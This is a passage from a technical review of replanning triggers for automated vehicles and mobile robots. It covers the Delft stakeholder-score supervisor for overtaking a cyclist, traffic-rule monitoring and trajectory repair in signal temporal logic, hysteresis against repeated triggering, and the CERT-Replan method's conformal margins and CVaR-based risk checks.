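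The driver's score also keeps falling during the overtake, because the clock runs whether the car is behind, alongside or ahead of the cyclist. So the driver counts as increasingly dissatisfied even while the car is doing what the driver wanted.

Under the published rule, the supervisor would therefore order a new plan at every time step from the first trigger until the car was 12 m ahead of the bicycle. With 0.1-second steps, it could order dozens of new plans in one overtake. Each search would start afresh from the car's current position, and the planner's cost function does not favour the path the car has already begun to follow. Suryana and colleagues describe only one replan, so their software may well suppress the others, but the published rule has no waiting time or other condition that would do so.

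The road authority's score would probably not trigger replanning at any point in the overtake unless the car went beyond the middle of the opposite lane, even though the car is breaking the authority's rule. The scores of the two people who benefit from the overtake could still trigger replanning.

### Scoring the present moment

Suryana and colleagues first define the problem over a whole plan. The car should find the series of commands with the lowest total cost over the horizon, subject to limits on its motion and safety, while keeping every stakeholder's score at or above its threshold at every step. The replanning trigger is much weaker because it uses only the scores at the current step.

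The supervisor therefore acts late. In the simulation, it acted only after the driver's score had fallen below 0.7, even though the slow cyclist and the forbidden lane were there from the beginning and a forecast covering the next 12 seconds would have shown the drop.

Forecasting the scores would take more than running the existing controller further ahead. The controller predicts the car's position, heading and speed, but the scores also depend on the cyclist's position and on the time already spent nearby. Its horizon would have to be much longer as well, since 13 steps cover only 1.3 seconds. (The paper defines the scores as functions of the car's state and its control commands, but none of the three formulas uses the commands.)

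Taken literally, the stricter formulation would rule out the overtake that the paper presents as an improvement. On a 7 m road, any overtake lowers the cyclist's score below the 0.7 threshold, and following within 12 m for long enough does the same to the driver's score. The vehicle can keep all three scores above the threshold indefinitely only by staying more than 12 m behind the cyclist, where the delay does not affect the driver's score.

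Treating the threshold as a warning avoids this. Suryana and colleagues say that a low score signals that the current plan may no longer reflect some stakeholder's priorities, but they do not claim that it identifies the best action. A short dip in the cyclist's score can then be acceptable if it ends a long period of close following, which is sensible and matches how people usually think about overtaking. But the trigger rule cannot distinguish a brief dip that is part of the manoeuvre from a new problem that calls for another plan.

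### One response to every trigger

The supervisor computes a separate score for each stakeholder, but Suryana and colleagues describe the same response to any low score, which is to let the planner search areas that traffic rules forbid. This makes sense when the driver is stuck behind a bicycle, but much less sense when the road authority's score caused the trigger. Suppose the car has drifted 2 m over the centre line and the authority's score has dropped to 0.67. The supervisor orders a new plan, and the planner reduces the penalty for being on the wrong side of the road. The new path could easily leave the car there for longer.

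There can also be a simpler way to raise a low score for the cyclist than overtaking. If the car is 6 m behind the bicycle, it could slow down slightly and follow at 9 m. The planner cannot choose this because it optimises only the shape of the path. A separate step sets the reference speeds, and none of the four terms in the cost function concerns the gap to a moving road user. When a short following distance lowers the score, the planner therefore searches for a path around the bicycle.

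The supervisor also does not check the new path before the car follows it. It evaluates how well the path serves the stakeholders only as the car drives along it. Suryana and colleagues say only that the relaxed search could produce a trajectory with a "potentially higher" score. In their companion paper, the system generates several trajectories after the trigger and scores each one, but the loop in the supervision paper lacks this step.

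If the planner handles moving traffic as Rahmani and colleagues describe, it would ignore an approaching lorry and could return a path through the opposite lane. Collision avoidance could then respond to the lorry only by braking the car to a stop somewhere along that path. If the car had already pulled out, it could stop in the lorry's lane. The experiment did not test this because its scenario has only one car and one cyclist.

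### What the saved time is worth

The experiment's most concrete result is that the supervised car arrived 17 seconds earlier, but a timer that relaxed the traffic rule after 11.5 seconds would have produced the same gain. The driver's score depends only on time as long as the car stays within 12 m of the cyclist, so in this run the supervisor was in effect a timer with a distance condition. The supervisor's other two scores played no part in starting the overtake.

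A planner with a permanently low penalty for forbidden areas might have arrived even sooner, because it could have overtaken without waiting. Speed alone is therefore a poor argument for the supervisor. A better argument is that the car should break the rule only when people's reasons justify it. To support that, an experiment would need situations in which overtaking is wrong, such as when a car is coming the other way or a cyclist is about to turn off. The supervised car would have to stay behind in those situations, even when a simple timer would have made it overtake. Neither run includes such a situation.

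The gain also depends on the length of the road, so the halved travel time on this course is little guide to how the method performs in general. If the cyclist rode at 5 km/h, as in the companion paper, the unsupervised car covered only about 50 m in its 35 seconds. Over 500 m, it would need six minutes, while a car that overtook after 11.5 seconds and then drove at the 30 km/h limit would need a little over one minute. On a road shorter than the simulated one, the supervisor might save no time.

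The runs do show that the parts can work together, which is a reasonable result for a first demonstration. The supervisor detected a low score, the planner found a path through an area it normally avoids, and the controller followed that path to within centimetres.

### The case for a simple supervisor

Suryana and colleagues defend the design mainly for its simplicity. It saves computation, and they argue that engineers can also add the supervisor to an existing vehicle without redesigning the planner or the controller. The scores also provide a readable explanation for each change of plan. After the simulated overtake, an investigator could see that the search started because the driver's score had fallen below 0.7.

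The readable explanation is probably the strongest of these advantages. A timer would record only that time had run out, while the supervisor's record identifies the stakeholder and shows the other two scores at that moment. The record is only as good as the formulas, but an investigator can inspect and criticise a formula much more easily than a large set of planning weights.

Saving computing time is a weaker reason to call the planner less often. In Rahmani and colleagues' benchmark, the search for an overtaking path took 0.02 seconds. At that speed, the planner could run at every 0.1-second step, and calling it less often would save little. But the search can be far slower. In another of their tests, it took 9.34 seconds before they adjusted the weights in the estimate and 0.05 seconds afterward. The saving might therefore be substantial for a planner with poorly chosen weights or a more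 complicated scene.

According to the paper's conclusion, the supervisor requires no changes to the core planner, but the demonstration depended on a planner that, unlike Rahmani and colleagues' original version, treats traffic rules as an adjustable penalty. A company whose planner excludes forbidden areas outright would have to change it before the supervisor could have any effect in the cyclist scenario.

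Suryana and colleagues acknowledge many of the supervisor's limitations, including that it does not resolve conflicts between stakeholders. They want future work to base the thresholds on data from people and to test the system in less predictable surroundings. In a proposition published with his dissertation, Suryana also argues that tracking human reasons must involve every component of a vehicle's decision-making, from perception and prediction to control. A supervisor that scores only the present state covers a small part of this decision-making.

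They also concede that a threshold cannot capture how human drivers judge whether it is safe to pass, for instance when traffic is approaching or on a hilly road with poor visibility. The car's speed and position when replanning is triggered may also determine whether a workable new path exists. Both points apply to the driver's score, which depends on elapsed time and the distance to the cyclist but not on the road ahead. The score can reach 0.7 just before the brow of a hill or on a clear, straight road, and in both places the supervisor would trigger the same search for a path through the opposite lane.

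## Checking the plan before it is carried out

The Delft supervisor reacts only after a score falls below its threshold. A monitor that checks the planned trajectory instead can find a problem in time to avoid it. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have built such a monitor for traffic rules, along with a method that changes only the later part of a faulty plan. A supervisor that checks plans against people's reasons could reuse much of this system, although the researchers did not design it for patience or comfort.

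### Signal temporal logic

To check a plan automatically, a monitor needs rules that a computer can evaluate over a whole trajectory. Engineers often write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest statements are comparisons, such as "the clearance to the cyclist is at least 1.5 m". "And", "or" and "not" combine comparisons, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every step of an interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one or more steps. "Until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Some operators refer to the past, so a rule can require that a car stopped before it entered a junction.

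Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give the speed limit as an example:

always, from time 0 to T: v(t) < v_max

Here v(t) is the car's speed at time t, v_max is the limit, and T is the length of the drive or plan being checked.

A trajectory either satisfies or breaks such a rule, and the logic also assigns the trajectory a robustness value, the margin by which it does so. For a single comparison, the robustness is the distance between the quantity and its limit, positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, while "or" takes the larger, because one satisfied alternative is enough. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval, and "eventually" the largest.

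Suppose a car plans to pass a cyclist and must keep at least 1.5 m of clearance throughout. The plan has eight steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned clearance (m) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Margin (m) | +1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The average clearance is 1.73 m, which would pass, but the robustness is −0.5 m because the car comes within 1.0 m of the cyclist at step 5. The plan first breaks the rule at step 4.

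The average is misleading here because 2.5 m of clearance at the start doesn't help the cyclist at step 5. The Delft companion paper averages its reason scores over a trajectory, which could mislead in the same way. But the worst value doesn't reflect how long the car stays too close. A plan that kept the car 1.0 m from the cyclist at all eight steps would also have a robustness of −0.5 m, although most cyclists would presumably find it much worse. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023), which deals with a related logic, acknowledges that a measure built on the worst value can be very pessimistic.

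*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) replaces the minimum and maximum with averages, but a trajectory still gets a positive score only if it satisfies the rule. When some steps break an "always" rule, the score averages the shortfalls over all steps, counting steps that satisfy the rule as zero, so they cannot cancel the violations. Without the paper's rescaling, the plan in the table scores −0.9/8, or about −0.11, while the plan that stays at 1.0 m scores −0.5. A supervisor could use a measure like this to tell a brief dip during an overtake from lasting discomfort, which the Delft trigger cannot do.

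The result also depends on the limit. The rule catalogue in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) requires a clearance of 1.5 m plus 0.05 m per unit of speed, multiplied by a strictness factor of 1.25 after the two are added. If speed is in metres per second, a car passing at 30 km/h must leave 2.4 m. The plan in the table would then break the rule from step 1 onward.

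### Short plans and long memories

A plan covers only a few seconds, so no monitor can confirm from it that a car will *always* obey a rule. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to monitor records that are still too short to show whether a rule holds. The Munich group follows a common convention for "always" rules and treats the time after the plan ends as free of violations, so passing the check means only that the plan itself contains no violation.

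If a car has already passed a cyclist with 1.0 m of clearance, the worst margin of the whole drive stays at −0.5 m or below whatever the car does next, so it no longer helps a planner choose between a considerate continuation and a slightly less considerate one. Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025), in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore score only the part of the trajectory still ahead, against a version of the rule that they update as time passes. In their simulations, a controller using this measure outperformed one using ordinary robustness.

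A supervisor that checks plans against the driver's patience would need to update its rules in a similar way. If the driver tolerates 12 seconds close behind a cyclist and has already waited 10, the next plan can keep the car there for only 2 more seconds. A monitor that scored each plan without counting the time already waited would never detect an overlong wait, because no single plan is long enough to cover it.

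### Time-to-violation and time-to-comply

A warning is useful only if the car can still act on it. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024, revised September 2025), Lin, Xing and colleagues therefore compute two times for every plan that breaks a traffic rule. The time-to-violation is the first step at which the planned trajectory breaks the rule (step 4 in the cyclist example). The time-to-comply is the last step at which the car can still switch to a trajectory that follows the rule.

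An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose steering away from the cyclist adds 0.1 m of clearance after one step, 0.3 m after two steps and at least 0.6 m after three or more. If the car starts steering at step 3, it has only 1.3 m of clearance at step 4, which is too little. If it starts at step 2, it has 1.5 m at step 4, 1.6 m at step 5 and at least 2.0 m at step 6. The time-to-comply is therefore step 2, two steps before the violation. A supervisor that acts only once the violation occurs, as the Delft supervisor does, would miss this deadline.

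Finding the exact time-to-comply would mean checking every possible way to drive, which would take far too long. Lin and colleagues instead test a few extreme manoeuvres, such as full braking, full acceleration and full steering, and use the latest moment at which any of them would still work as their estimate. Since they test only a few manoeuvres, the estimate can be earlier than the true deadline, but it can't be later if the car model is accurate.

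Their method changes the plan only after this point. They argue that departing from the plan late simplifies the optimisation and leaves more time to react, and that designers of safety systems prefer to intervene as late as possible. This makes sense for a stop line but is less obviously right for passing a cyclist, who sees a car closing in and doesn't know that it will swerve away at the last workable moment. The cyclist could be frightened even if the car keeps the full 1.5 m away.

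### Repairing the later part of a plan

The repair software sits between the planner and the controller. It uses only the planner's output, so it works with any planner. Before the drive, Lin and colleagues break each traffic rule down into alternative ways to comply. Their stop-line rule, for instance, requires a car to stand still in front of the line for at least three seconds before it enters the junction. A plan can comply by including the three-second stop, or by keeping the car behind the line until the plan ends.

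During the drive, a solver selects which alternative to aim for. It uses satisfiability modulo theories, a technique that separates the logic of a problem from its physics. The logical part finds a set of conditions that would make the whole rule true, and the physical part checks whether the car can meet them. If it can't, the solver rules out that set and tries another.

The order of the proposals affects the speed of the search, so the solver starts with the conditions that look easiest to change. Lin and colleagues estimate how easy each condition is to change with a measure from *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022), which is based on how often the condition holds across many sampled futures for the car. A condition that the plan breaks but most sampled futures satisfy has a value just below zero, and a small change in driving may be enough to satisfy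 it. The calculation would be slow to run while driving, so they run it in advance on recorded traffic, with 1,500 samples per situation, and train a statistical model to reproduce the results.

In one recorded scene, a car's planned trajectory would have crossed a stop line 3.0 seconds into the plan without the required stop. The solver's first proposal depended on a condition about the past, which no manoeuvre could satisfy. It then proposed keeping the line in front of the car for the rest of the plan. The car could do this by braking as late as 2.4 seconds into the plan, so the first 2.4 seconds stayed unchanged.

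To compute the rest, the software first works out the reachable sets, which are the positions and speeds the car could reach at each later step while meeting the chosen conditions and avoiding collisions. An exact calculation would take too long, so the software makes the sets slightly too large to ensure that they don't exclude any valid trajectory. If a set is empty, the software abandons the proposal early. Otherwise, an optimiser looks for a trajectory inside the sets that, for example, avoids hard or suddenly changing acceleration.

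Because the sets are slightly too large, the new trajectory may still break the rule by a small margin. The monitor therefore checks it again and releases it only if it passes. The Delft supervision loop has no such step. If the solver runs out of proposals, Lin and colleagues suggest falling back on a trajectory that brings the car to safety or one that breaks the rules as little as possible.

### Success rates and computing times

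Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways and junctions. Each scene lasted at most four seconds and contained a vehicle that broke a rule. The researchers compared repair with two ways of replanning the whole trajectory. The first writes the rules into a single large optimisation problem. The second generates many candidate trajectories and checks them in order of cost. The computing times in the table come from one example scene for each rule.

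| | Repair | Replanning by optimisation | Replanning by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance and speed limit: success | 98.5% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Safe distance and speed limit: time | 127 ms | 1,708 ms | 1,408 ms |
| Stop line: success | 98.9% | 69.7% | 67.0% |
| Stop line: time | 88 ms | 699 ms | 218 ms |
| Priority at junctions: success | 75.0% | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| Priority at junctions: time | 193 ms | 2,401 ms | 1,812 ms |

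The gain in speed is large and consistent. Over all 150 scenes, repair took 114 ms on average and less than 200 ms in more than 96% of cases. Repair also became faster as a possible collision came closer, because the car had fewer options to examine, while replanning by sampling became slower.

The success rates are harder to interpret. All three methods did about equally well on the distance and speed rules. On the priority rules, replanning by optimisation failed in two thirds of the scenes because it had to approximate the area where the vehicles' paths cross with a simple shape, which was too large to leave room for a solution. Repair failed in a quarter of these scenes, sometimes because no lawful trajectory existed from the starting position. A replanner designed around the priority rules might close some of the gap.

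Full replanning doesn't have to take seconds. Rahmani and colleagues' path search was much faster, although it did not check rules in temporal logic.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether it helps to wait until the time-to-comply before changing the plan. For the stop-line rule, changing the plan from its first step raised the average computing time from 91 to 115 ms and made the trajectory jerkier. For the priority rule, changing the plan from its first step cut the average computing time from 181 to 117 ms and made the trajectory slightly smoother. They conclude that how to choose the starting point is still an open question.

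They then ran the method in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic vehicle physics, paired with a planner that accounts for only a few traffic rules. The planner kept producing plans that broke the stop-line rule, but the software repaired them, and the car stopped at the line for the required three seconds. In another run, the car gave way to oncoming traffic before turning left.

On the road, the group used a Volkswagen van equipped for automated driving, with a planner that had no explicit traffic rules. The van stopped at the line, but for about five seconds instead of three, because sensor processing slowed down planning, monitoring and repair. Two extra seconds at a stop line do no harm, but in the example scene for the priority rule, the car had to start braking within one second, and a similar delay could have used up all the available time. The group presents the simulator and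 road runs as individual demonstrations, without success rates.

### The case against replanning everything

Besides the computing time, Lin and colleagues object that frequent full replanning can make a car's behaviour unpredictable and inconsistent, which may confuse other people on the road. A planner that starts afresh each time may find two routes almost equally good and switch between them after a tiny change in the scene. A cyclist might then see the car pull out and pull back in. Repair avoids some of this inconsistency by keeping the first part of the plan.

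The objection to full replanning is plausible, and it is relevant to the Delft supervisor, whose published rule could trigger dozens of new plans during a single overtake. But the Munich experiments did not test it. They measured computing time, success and the smoothness of individual trajectories, but not how much one plan differed from the next or whether other road users found the repaired behaviour easier to predict.

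Even a repair that keeps the start of a plan can reverse a car's course when the car's predictions about other people change. In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Repair in Compliance with Formalized Traffic Rules*, Wang, Lin and Althoff (2024) describe a simulated car that starts to change lanes under a repaired plan. After 1.7 seconds, it predicts that the driver behind in the next lane will not make room, and a second repair steers it back.

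### What the monitor assumes about other people

Any rule about a cyclist depends on where the cyclist will be, which the car can only predict. In the CARLA runs, Lin and colleagues assumed that every other vehicle would keep its current acceleration. An earlier version of the method, in Lin and Althoff's *Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repairing using Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, represented another vehicle by its most likely trajectory. In both cases, the check is valid only if the prediction is roughly right. Mehdipour and colleagues contrast this kind of monitoring, which evaluates one course of events, with formal verification, which is harder because it must cover all the uncertainties.

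Robustness gives some protection against bad predictions. If a plan keeps a margin of 0.5 m over the required clearance, the cyclist can ride up to 0.5 m closer to the car's path than predicted and the car will still obey the rule. At step 3 of the example plan, the margin is only 0.1 m, so a slight wobble by the cyclist would break the rule. Prediction errors also change over time, so a margin that is adequate now may be too small a few seconds later.

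A fixed prediction also leaves out how people react to the car. Wang, Lin and Althoff tested a car approaching a slow vehicle with another car alongside in the next lane. The older repair method ruled out a lane change and made the car brake. Their new version predicts how the other driver would respond, using a "courtesy factor" from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight the driver gives to the first car's goals relative to their own. With a factor of 0.5, it predicted that the other driver would brake to make room, so the first car changed lanes. Across randomly varied versions of this scene and a junction scene, the new method repaired 97.2% of plans and the older one 91.6%.

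Part of this improvement comes from leaving other people worse off. In the lane-change example, the cost to the driver who made room, which covers comfort, speed and progress, rose by 45.5%. The manoeuvre was lawful, so a monitor of traffic rules would not have flagged it, but a supervisor with a score for that driver might have.

Wang's *CARVE* (2026), from McGill University, limits what a car may ask of other people instead of predicting whether they will cooperate. The car may request nothing from anyone who has priority. It may ask a driver who has to give way to slow down by up to 80% of what is physically possible within five seconds, and it keeps a fallback in case the driver does not respond. On 589 recorded conflicts, changing only the car's own plan resolved 35.8%, while allowing such requests resolved 98.6%. The 35.8% figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic, because Wang selected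 conflicts in which the car's initial manoeuvre broke a rule and the people involved later resolved the situation.

The limit on requests is also generous. A driver who has to give way could be asked to slow from 36 km/h to about 7 km/h. The rule for people with priority is much stricter, and it would apply to an overtake through the opposite lane. The car may not count on an oncoming lorry to slow down at all.

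### From traffic law to people's reasons

The Munich method depends on rules with a legal source. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues started from German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They restated each rule in precise everyday language, defined the terms it needed and then wrote it as a formula. A lawyer can check the restated rule against the law without reading the formula.

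Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) argue in *No More Traffic Tickets* that traffic rules should be stated explicitly in one place instead of being left implicit throughout a vehicle's software. The same argument supports making reason scores explicit, because people need to be able to find a formula in order to criticise it.

Even when a rule comes from the law, engineers have to choose numbers to apply it. Maierhofer and colleagues calculate a safe following distance from both vehicles' speeds and braking ability and the follower's reaction time. With their values, which include a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car following another at 108 km/h needs only about 11 m. The two-second gap commonly recommended to human drivers would be 60 m at that speed. The law requires enough distance for the car to stop in time, and most of the difference between the two figures comes from what the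 engineers assume about the car.

Normal driving is also often unlawful. When the group checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, only about 37% obeyed every rule tested. About 63% kept a safe distance and 78% kept to the speed rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a legal monitor that ran on 20 automated vehicles during a competition in China. More than half of the vehicles failed to give way properly to road users such as pedestrians at marked crossings. The monitor checked trajectories the vehicles had already driven, so it could record violations but not prevent them.

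A monitor that checked only legal rules would keep the car stuck behind the cyclist. It would accept a plan to stay behind but flag a plan to overtake, because overtaking crosses the double line, and the repair would put the car back behind the bicycle. German law forbids driving slowly enough to impede traffic, but the formula for this rule exempts a car behind a slow vehicle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) distinguishes rules that a planner enforces strictly from soft rules that it may break for a penalty. If the Delft planner treated the line as a soft rule and the monitor treated it as a strict one, the monitor would cancel every overtake that the supervisor had requested.

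There is no agreed equivalent of a traffic code for patience and comfort. According to *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert in the Delft interviews thought that waiting beside an empty lane would seem "stupid" to human drivers. But the expert had no written limit to cite for how many seconds of waiting are too many.

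Engineers can still write formulas for such reasons. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) measures passenger discomfort by how far braking exceeds a comfortable level, and obstruction of traffic by the difference between the speed limit and the car's lowest speed. By the second measure, a car that slows to 5 km/h for one second scores as badly as one that drives at 5 km/h for ten minutes. Unlike legal formulas, which a lawyer can compare with the statute, these formulas can only be compared with people's judgement. Mehdipour and colleagues note that even for pedestrian clearance, it isn't obvious which combinations of distance and speed would look dangerous to the pedestrian, and they suggest learning such values from data.

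*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) offers a better way to express patience in a rule. It adds an operator that counts the total time a condition holds, even with interruptions. A rule could then limit a car to 12 of the next 60 seconds within 12 m of a cyclist, and dropping back briefly would not reset the count.

Such a rule would work only if the plan extended far enough ahead. A car driving 25 km/h faster than the bicycle takes just over three seconds to get from 10 m behind it to 12 m ahead, plus the time to pull out and accelerate. To keep the Delft driver's score from reaching its trigger at 11.78 seconds, the car would have to start overtaking well before it had spent 8.6 seconds close behind the cyclist. With the three-second plans from the CARLA runs, the monitor would detect the problem only at about 8.8 seconds, which is too late. With the five-second plans from the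 road test, it would detect the problem at about 6.8 seconds, which might be just early enough.

A repair solver would also make mistakes in the formulas more serious. Once the driver's time has run out, the only way to restore the Delft score is to get more than 12 m away from the cyclist. A car 11 m behind the bicycle can do that most easily by braking gently and dropping back a little over a metre. The repaired plan would pass the monitor's check, but the driver would still be stuck behind the cyclist.

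## When to replan as the surroundings change

A new plan helps only if the machine can still carry it out. Suppose the car needs six seconds to overtake the cyclist, and the opposite lane will stay empty for eight more seconds before a lorry arrives. If the supervisor triggers replanning now, the car can overtake safely with two seconds to spare, but if it triggers three seconds later, the car has to wait for the lorry to pass. The Munich group's time-to-comply gives this kind of deadline, but it holds only if the scene develops as predicted.

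Triggering replanning as early as possible can also cause problems. The cyclist may be about to turn into a side street, which would make overtaking a needless risk. Every search for a new plan also takes computing time, and a machine that keeps changing its plan may waver between two routes. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) warn in *SanD-Planner* that a robot that wavers in front of an obstacle may hit it. Their planner therefore takes the heading of the last chosen plan as an input, so that the next plan tends to continue in the same direction. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) deals with a related problem in a driving system that chooses a path again for every camera frame and may switch between acceptable paths with different speeds. The paper's method keeps the shape of the chosen path but adjusts the timing along it, so that the motion continues from the previous plan.

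Some robots replan continually instead of waiting for a trigger. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, simulated a robot that has to reach a moving person in a crowd. While it executes one command, it computes the next from what it saw when the current command began. By the time the next command ends, the observations behind it are two planning periods old. A well-timed trigger also gains little if the planner can't change its path. In the same simulations, at the highest crowd density (up to 200 people), a planner that could only change speed along a fixed path reached its target safely 31 percentage points less often than one that could also steer.

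### Repeated triggering near a threshold

A score that hovers around its threshold can trigger replanning repeatedly. Under the corrected Delft formula, the cyclist's score is 0.705 when the car has just settled 6.25 m behind. If the sensors read 6.15 m at the next time step, the score falls to 0.691, below the threshold of 0.7. Sensor errors of ten centimetres could therefore make the supervisor trigger replanning several times a second, although nothing on the road has changed.

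One remedy is a minimum interval between changes, which control engineers call a dwell time. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, use it in a robot that switches between a learned controller and a more dependable fallback. The robot switches to the fallback as soon as the learned controller's next command would take it out of the safe region, but it waits a minimum time before switching back. Without the wait, the robot could alternate between the controllers and become unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. A supervisor that orders new plans can't exempt the safe change from the wait in this way, because neither keeping the old plan nor replacing it is always the safer choice. A minimum interval would therefore delay necessary replans as well as needless ones.

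Another remedy is hysteresis, which means separate thresholds for switching on and off. The Delft supervisor could trigger when the score falls below 0.7 and then not trigger again until the score has first risen above 0.8. After a trigger at 6.2 m, the car would have to fall back to 6.9 m from the cyclist before that distance could cause another trigger, so a ten-centimetre error would no longer matter. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that, for a general class of switching systems, such a gap guarantees a minimum time between switches.

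The Delft driver's score can clear both thresholds at once when the car drops back past 12 m, so the gap between them doesn't add the expected delay. Hysteresis could also block new searches for too long. If the first search fails because of oncoming traffic, the driver's score stays low after the traffic has gone, and the supervisor never triggers a second search. The supervisor would need a rule for trying again after a set time.

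Hysteresis doesn't always make a difference. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested three hysteresis settings on a simulated robot that switched between controllers, with ten runs per set-up, and found that the setting had no systematic effect on how well the robot followed its path. The robot switched from one fallback controller to another only when this would shorten its recovery, and that rule already prevented rapid alternation.

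A supervisor can also wait for several bad verdicts before raising an alarm, because a driving model that replans every 100 ms may replace a bad plan before the car has carried out much of it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) therefore considers alarms that require a set number of bad verdicts within a window of recent plans. The longest window covers five plans, or 0.4 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a driver's patience, but a car at 30 km/h travels more than three metres in 0.4 seconds.

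Frequent replanning does not necessarily mean that a trigger is too sensitive. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, routinely replans during turns to adjust its trajectory. According to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it also attaches a message to the new trajectory that gives the reason for replanning and the object or vehicle responsible. Counting a supervisor's false alarms would require a similar record.

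### Learning from recent prediction errors

A fixed threshold does not account for how reliable the machine's predictions are at the moment. Suganda and Hu (2026) account for this reliability in CERT-Replan, the method they present in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*. It uses event-triggered replanning, which means the robot searches for a new plan when a condition is met rather than at set times. They developed it for small wheeled robots among moving obstacles, and it assesses only collision risk. A safety filter keeps the next command safe, while a separate monitor checks whether the robot should continue with its current plan.

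In the main experiments, the robot predicts that each obstacle will keep its present velocity. At every step, it compares each obstacle's actual position with the positions it predicted one to six steps earlier. It keeps a window of recent errors for each number of steps ahead and computes an error margin:

error margin = the (1 − α) quantile of the recent errors

With α at 0.1, the margin is large enough to cover 90% of the errors in the window. This is conformal calibration, and its attraction is that it makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The standard guarantee does assume that past and future errors are interchangeable, which stops being true when the surroundings change. CERT-Replan therefore uses an adaptive version that corrects α after every step:

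new α = old α + 0.01 × (0.1 − share of obstacles that missed)

An obstacle counts as a miss if its error was larger than the margin. If half the obstacles are misses, α falls from 0.100 to 0.096 and the margin moves up to a slightly higher quantile. If all of them are, α falls by 0.009 in one step, and if none are, it rises by only 0.001. This means α can fall, making the robot more cautious, up to nine times as fast as it can rise. But the margin can never exceed the largest error in the window, so the robot has no protection against a larger error until one has occurred.

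The robot computes such margins for both position and velocity and uses them to tighten a safety value for each obstacle. With the published settings, and leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the value is

h = v_apart + (d / v) × v_side² + d

Here d is the clearance beyond a required radius of 0.75 m, v is the relative speed, v_apart is the speed at which the robot and obstacle move apart, and v_side is the sideways part of their relative motion. A negative h means the situation is unsafe. Suppose an obstacle 2 m away approaches head-on at 1 m/s. The clearance is 1.25 m and v_apart is −1, so h is 0.25. If the robot's recent prediction errors are large enough to require margins of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, the clearance shrinks to 0.75 m, the closing speed rises to 1.5 m/s and h becomes −0.75, so the robot treats the same scene as unsafe.

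### Averaging the worst cases

Both the filter and the monitor use conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose a robot considers ten equally likely futures. Seven cause no loss, and the other three cause losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The ordinary average is 0.15, which makes the danger look small. The average of the worst 30% is 0.5. For a loss Y and a worst fraction β, the formula is

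CVaR = the minimum over z of [ z + average of max(Y − z, 0) / β ]

The minimum occurs when z is at the edge of the worst fraction, here 0.2. The second term then adds the average amount by which the worst outcomes exceed that edge, here 0.3.

CERT-Replan generates 16 possible futures for each obstacle by adding recent prediction errors to the current prediction. It then averages the worst fraction β of these futures, with β set between 0.05 and 0.30. When β is 0.05, that fraction is less than one future, so the average is simply the worst future.

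The filter looks for commands that keep the next safety value, averaged over the worst cases, at 60% or more of its present value, and picks the one closest to the planned command. It starts with the strictest β and relaxes it until some command qualifies. If none qualifies even at the loosest β, the robot uses the command that falls short by the least, and the shortfall becomes a reason to replan.

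### The trigger and the fallback

A filter that looks one step ahead can correct the same bad plan over and over until the robot reaches a place where no good command is left. The monitor is meant to raise the alarm sooner. For each obstacle and each step of the plan, it computes a risk

r = min(1, CVaR of the loss / η)

The loss is the amount by which the safety value falls below zero, and η sets the size of violation that counts in full. The monitor adds these risks to get a total, R. Replanning becomes due if R exceeds a total budget, if any single r exceeds its own smaller budget, or if the filter has fallen short. It starts only if a minimum interval has passed since the last replan.

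During that interval, the filter protects the robot, so waiting does little harm as long as the filter can find an acceptable command. But if the filter cannot find one immediately after a replan, the robot must still continue with the least bad command until the interval ends.

When replanning starts, the robot considers alternatives to its current plan: five speeds from the normal one down to a stop, sideways shifts of 1.0 or 1.5 m in either direction, and a detour behind the nearest high-risk obstacle. It computes the motion and risk for each and picks the best-scoring plan within the budgets. If no plan is within the budgets, it uses the one with the lowest R.

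This fallback can be a movement rather than a stop. If an obstacle is heading straight for the robot, moving aside may be less risky than standing still. The sum could still rank two bad plans wrongly. Each r is capped at 1, so a violation just over η and a head-on collision add the same amount at that step.

### How much the trigger helped

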